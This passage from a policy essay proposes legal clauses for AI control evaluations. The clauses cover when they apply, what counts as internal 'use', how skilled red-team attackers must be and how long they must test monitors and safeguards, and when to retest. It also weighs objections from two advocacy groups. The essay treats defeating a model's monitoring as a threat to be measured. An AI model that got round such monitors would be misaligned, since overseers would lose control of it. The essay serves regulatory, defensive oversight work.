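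A developer with a weak model can use the first exception by producing capability evaluations. The second is for a developer that trusts its model to behave well. Under the Code, that developer can largely avoid a control evaluation by saying that its argument doesn't depend on monitoring. Under this wording, few companies would want to use the second exception, because they would have to state that they would run the model with no monitoring, review or isolation at all, and show why that was acceptable.

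The clause deliberately puts the burden of proof on the developer. If it applied only "where a model is capable of causing a listed harm", a developer could avoid it by never checking what the model can do. A trigger based only on training compute would have the fault Newsom found in SB 1047, because it would apply equally to a model with no access to anything important and one that can rewrite live security tools.

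Both the trigger and the cost of the rule depend on what "using" means:

> "Using" a model includes running it inside the developer's company or at a contractor, before or without release, for research, training, testing or any other work. It does not include running the model in isolation to the extent necessary for a required control evaluation.

The word "deploy" in the state laws would exclude the internal coding model, and "extensive internal use" would be little better without a definition of "extensive". The clause includes contractors because of the breaches that followed a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner.

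Without the exception in the second sentence, the law would forbid the test it requires. But the exception relies on isolation that no one has yet tested against the new model. Developers can reduce this risk by having people and older models attack the test environment first. They can also do this before a training run, then repeat the test with the new model itself as training proceeds.

The quality clause has to prevent an easy pass:

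> The attackers must be at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model is, and must know what the model could learn about those safeguards. They must have at least 20 business days. The developer must report every attempt, the miss rate and its upper bound for each kind of attempt, and whether the attackers were still finding new ways to defeat the safeguards when they stopped.

If legislators set a simple limit, such as "the miss rate must not exceed 1%", without also requiring a level of testing effort, they would reward developers for hiring weaker testers. Suppose two inexperienced testers spend three days making 300 crude attempts to get past a developer's safeguards, and none succeeds, so the safeguards pass. A skilled team then spends a month on the same safeguards and gets 24 of 300 attempts through. The miss rate is now 8% and the safeguards fail, although nobody has changed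 them.

Reporting each kind separately also stops a developer from diluting a bad result with extra attempts that the monitor always catches.

The 20 days come from the Code's example and are easy to check, but a team could waste them, so the clause also includes a test of whether the attackers were still making progress. Requiring them to continue until they ran out of ideas would be too strict, since a persistent team might never finish. The comparison between the attackers' skill and the model's is the hardest part to prove, and a developer that can't find skilled enough attackers can't comply.

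The last clause keeps the result current:

> A developer must repeat the affected parts of the evaluation before making any change to the model, its access or its safeguards that could materially raise the miss rate. It must also repeat them within 14 days of an incident or near miss that casts doubt on the result. It may fix a known weakness immediately if it retests within 14 days. No result remains valid for more than six months.

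The word "could" matters because a duty that began only when the miss rate "has risen" would require a new test to find out whether a new test was due. Limiting the new test to "affected parts" saves money. For example, a developer that replaces its monitor can leave out attempts that never reach the monitor. The allowance for repairs keeps the rule from delaying urgent fixes. A clause that applied only to a "substantially modified" model, as in California's reporting duty, would not cover a new monitor or a smaller team of reviewers.

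The examples in Measure 7.6 of the Code, which covers updates to the Model Report, don't mention weaker safeguards. The EU could fix this by borrowing the phrase "materially less effective" from Measure 1.3. That measure requires signatories to reassess their overall framework if safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective and this materially undermines the framework.

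No single legal instrument could contain all five clauses. AI Office guidance could adopt the definition and most of the quality clause soon, while a revised Code would best suit the trigger and retesting clauses. Giving "using" its broad meaning requires an amendment to the AI Act. In the American states, developers could adopt all five clauses in their published frameworks now, but requiring them to do so would take a statute or, in New York, perhaps a rule that survived a legal challenge.

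### Objections from both sides

Critics of agency power would distrust a clause that left officials to interpret words such as "materially". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticizes the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The bill banned releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" but gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds. The essay argues that this left nearly every important decision to state agencies and sidelined elected legislators and the public. It overstates the bill's harm threshold as 100 million people instead of 100, and the governor's amendments later removed the ban. The argument still applies to any future rule under which officials judge whether safeguards are good enough.

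The strongest form of the objection is about fairness. A developer that faces a penalty of millions of dollars should be able to find out beforehand what the law requires. If the law requires only "reasonable" safeguards, officials can judge them unreasonable after an accident, when almost any safeguard that failed will look that way.

Legislators can meet much of this objection by putting the trigger, the minimum effort and the contents of the report in the statute, where a developer can check them before it acts. Officials would decide technical questions, such as what counts as a separate kind of attempt, and could first publish a draft and respond to comments. Legislators can't yet sensibly set the probability threshold that Reason wanted, because a fixed miss rate is so easy to manipulate. Some judgement will remain with officials or the courts.

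Critics of disclosure-only laws have the opposite worry. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no minimum standard for them. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Even if a company identified a substantial risk in a model already in use, the law would not require it to reduce that risk. The group also wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and safety measures the rules cover, since Congress can take years to update a statute.

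This criticism is particularly strong for control evaluations. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous knowledge, but they can't see the monitor the company uses on it internally. If the developer doesn't test that monitor, it can disclose to the public only that the monitor's effectiveness is unknown.

Defenders of SB 53 can respond that a framework must contain protocols to mitigate risk, so a court might reject one that said the company did nothing. They can also argue that disclosure gives legislators the evidence they need to write a better rule. In his veto message, Newsom asked for regulation informed by evidence about how AI systems develop, and a year of reported miss rates would provide that. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure miss rates, so legislators may never get this evidence unless they at least require developers to report whether they ran the test.

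Both groups object to a standard whose details are left for later. Reason fears that officials will set them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that the companies will. Specifying in law how good the test must be would leave officials and companies less to decide, but someone would still have to decide what miss rate is too high. In the EU, the signatory proposes a limit and the AI Office can challenge it, whereas in California and New York no official has that job.
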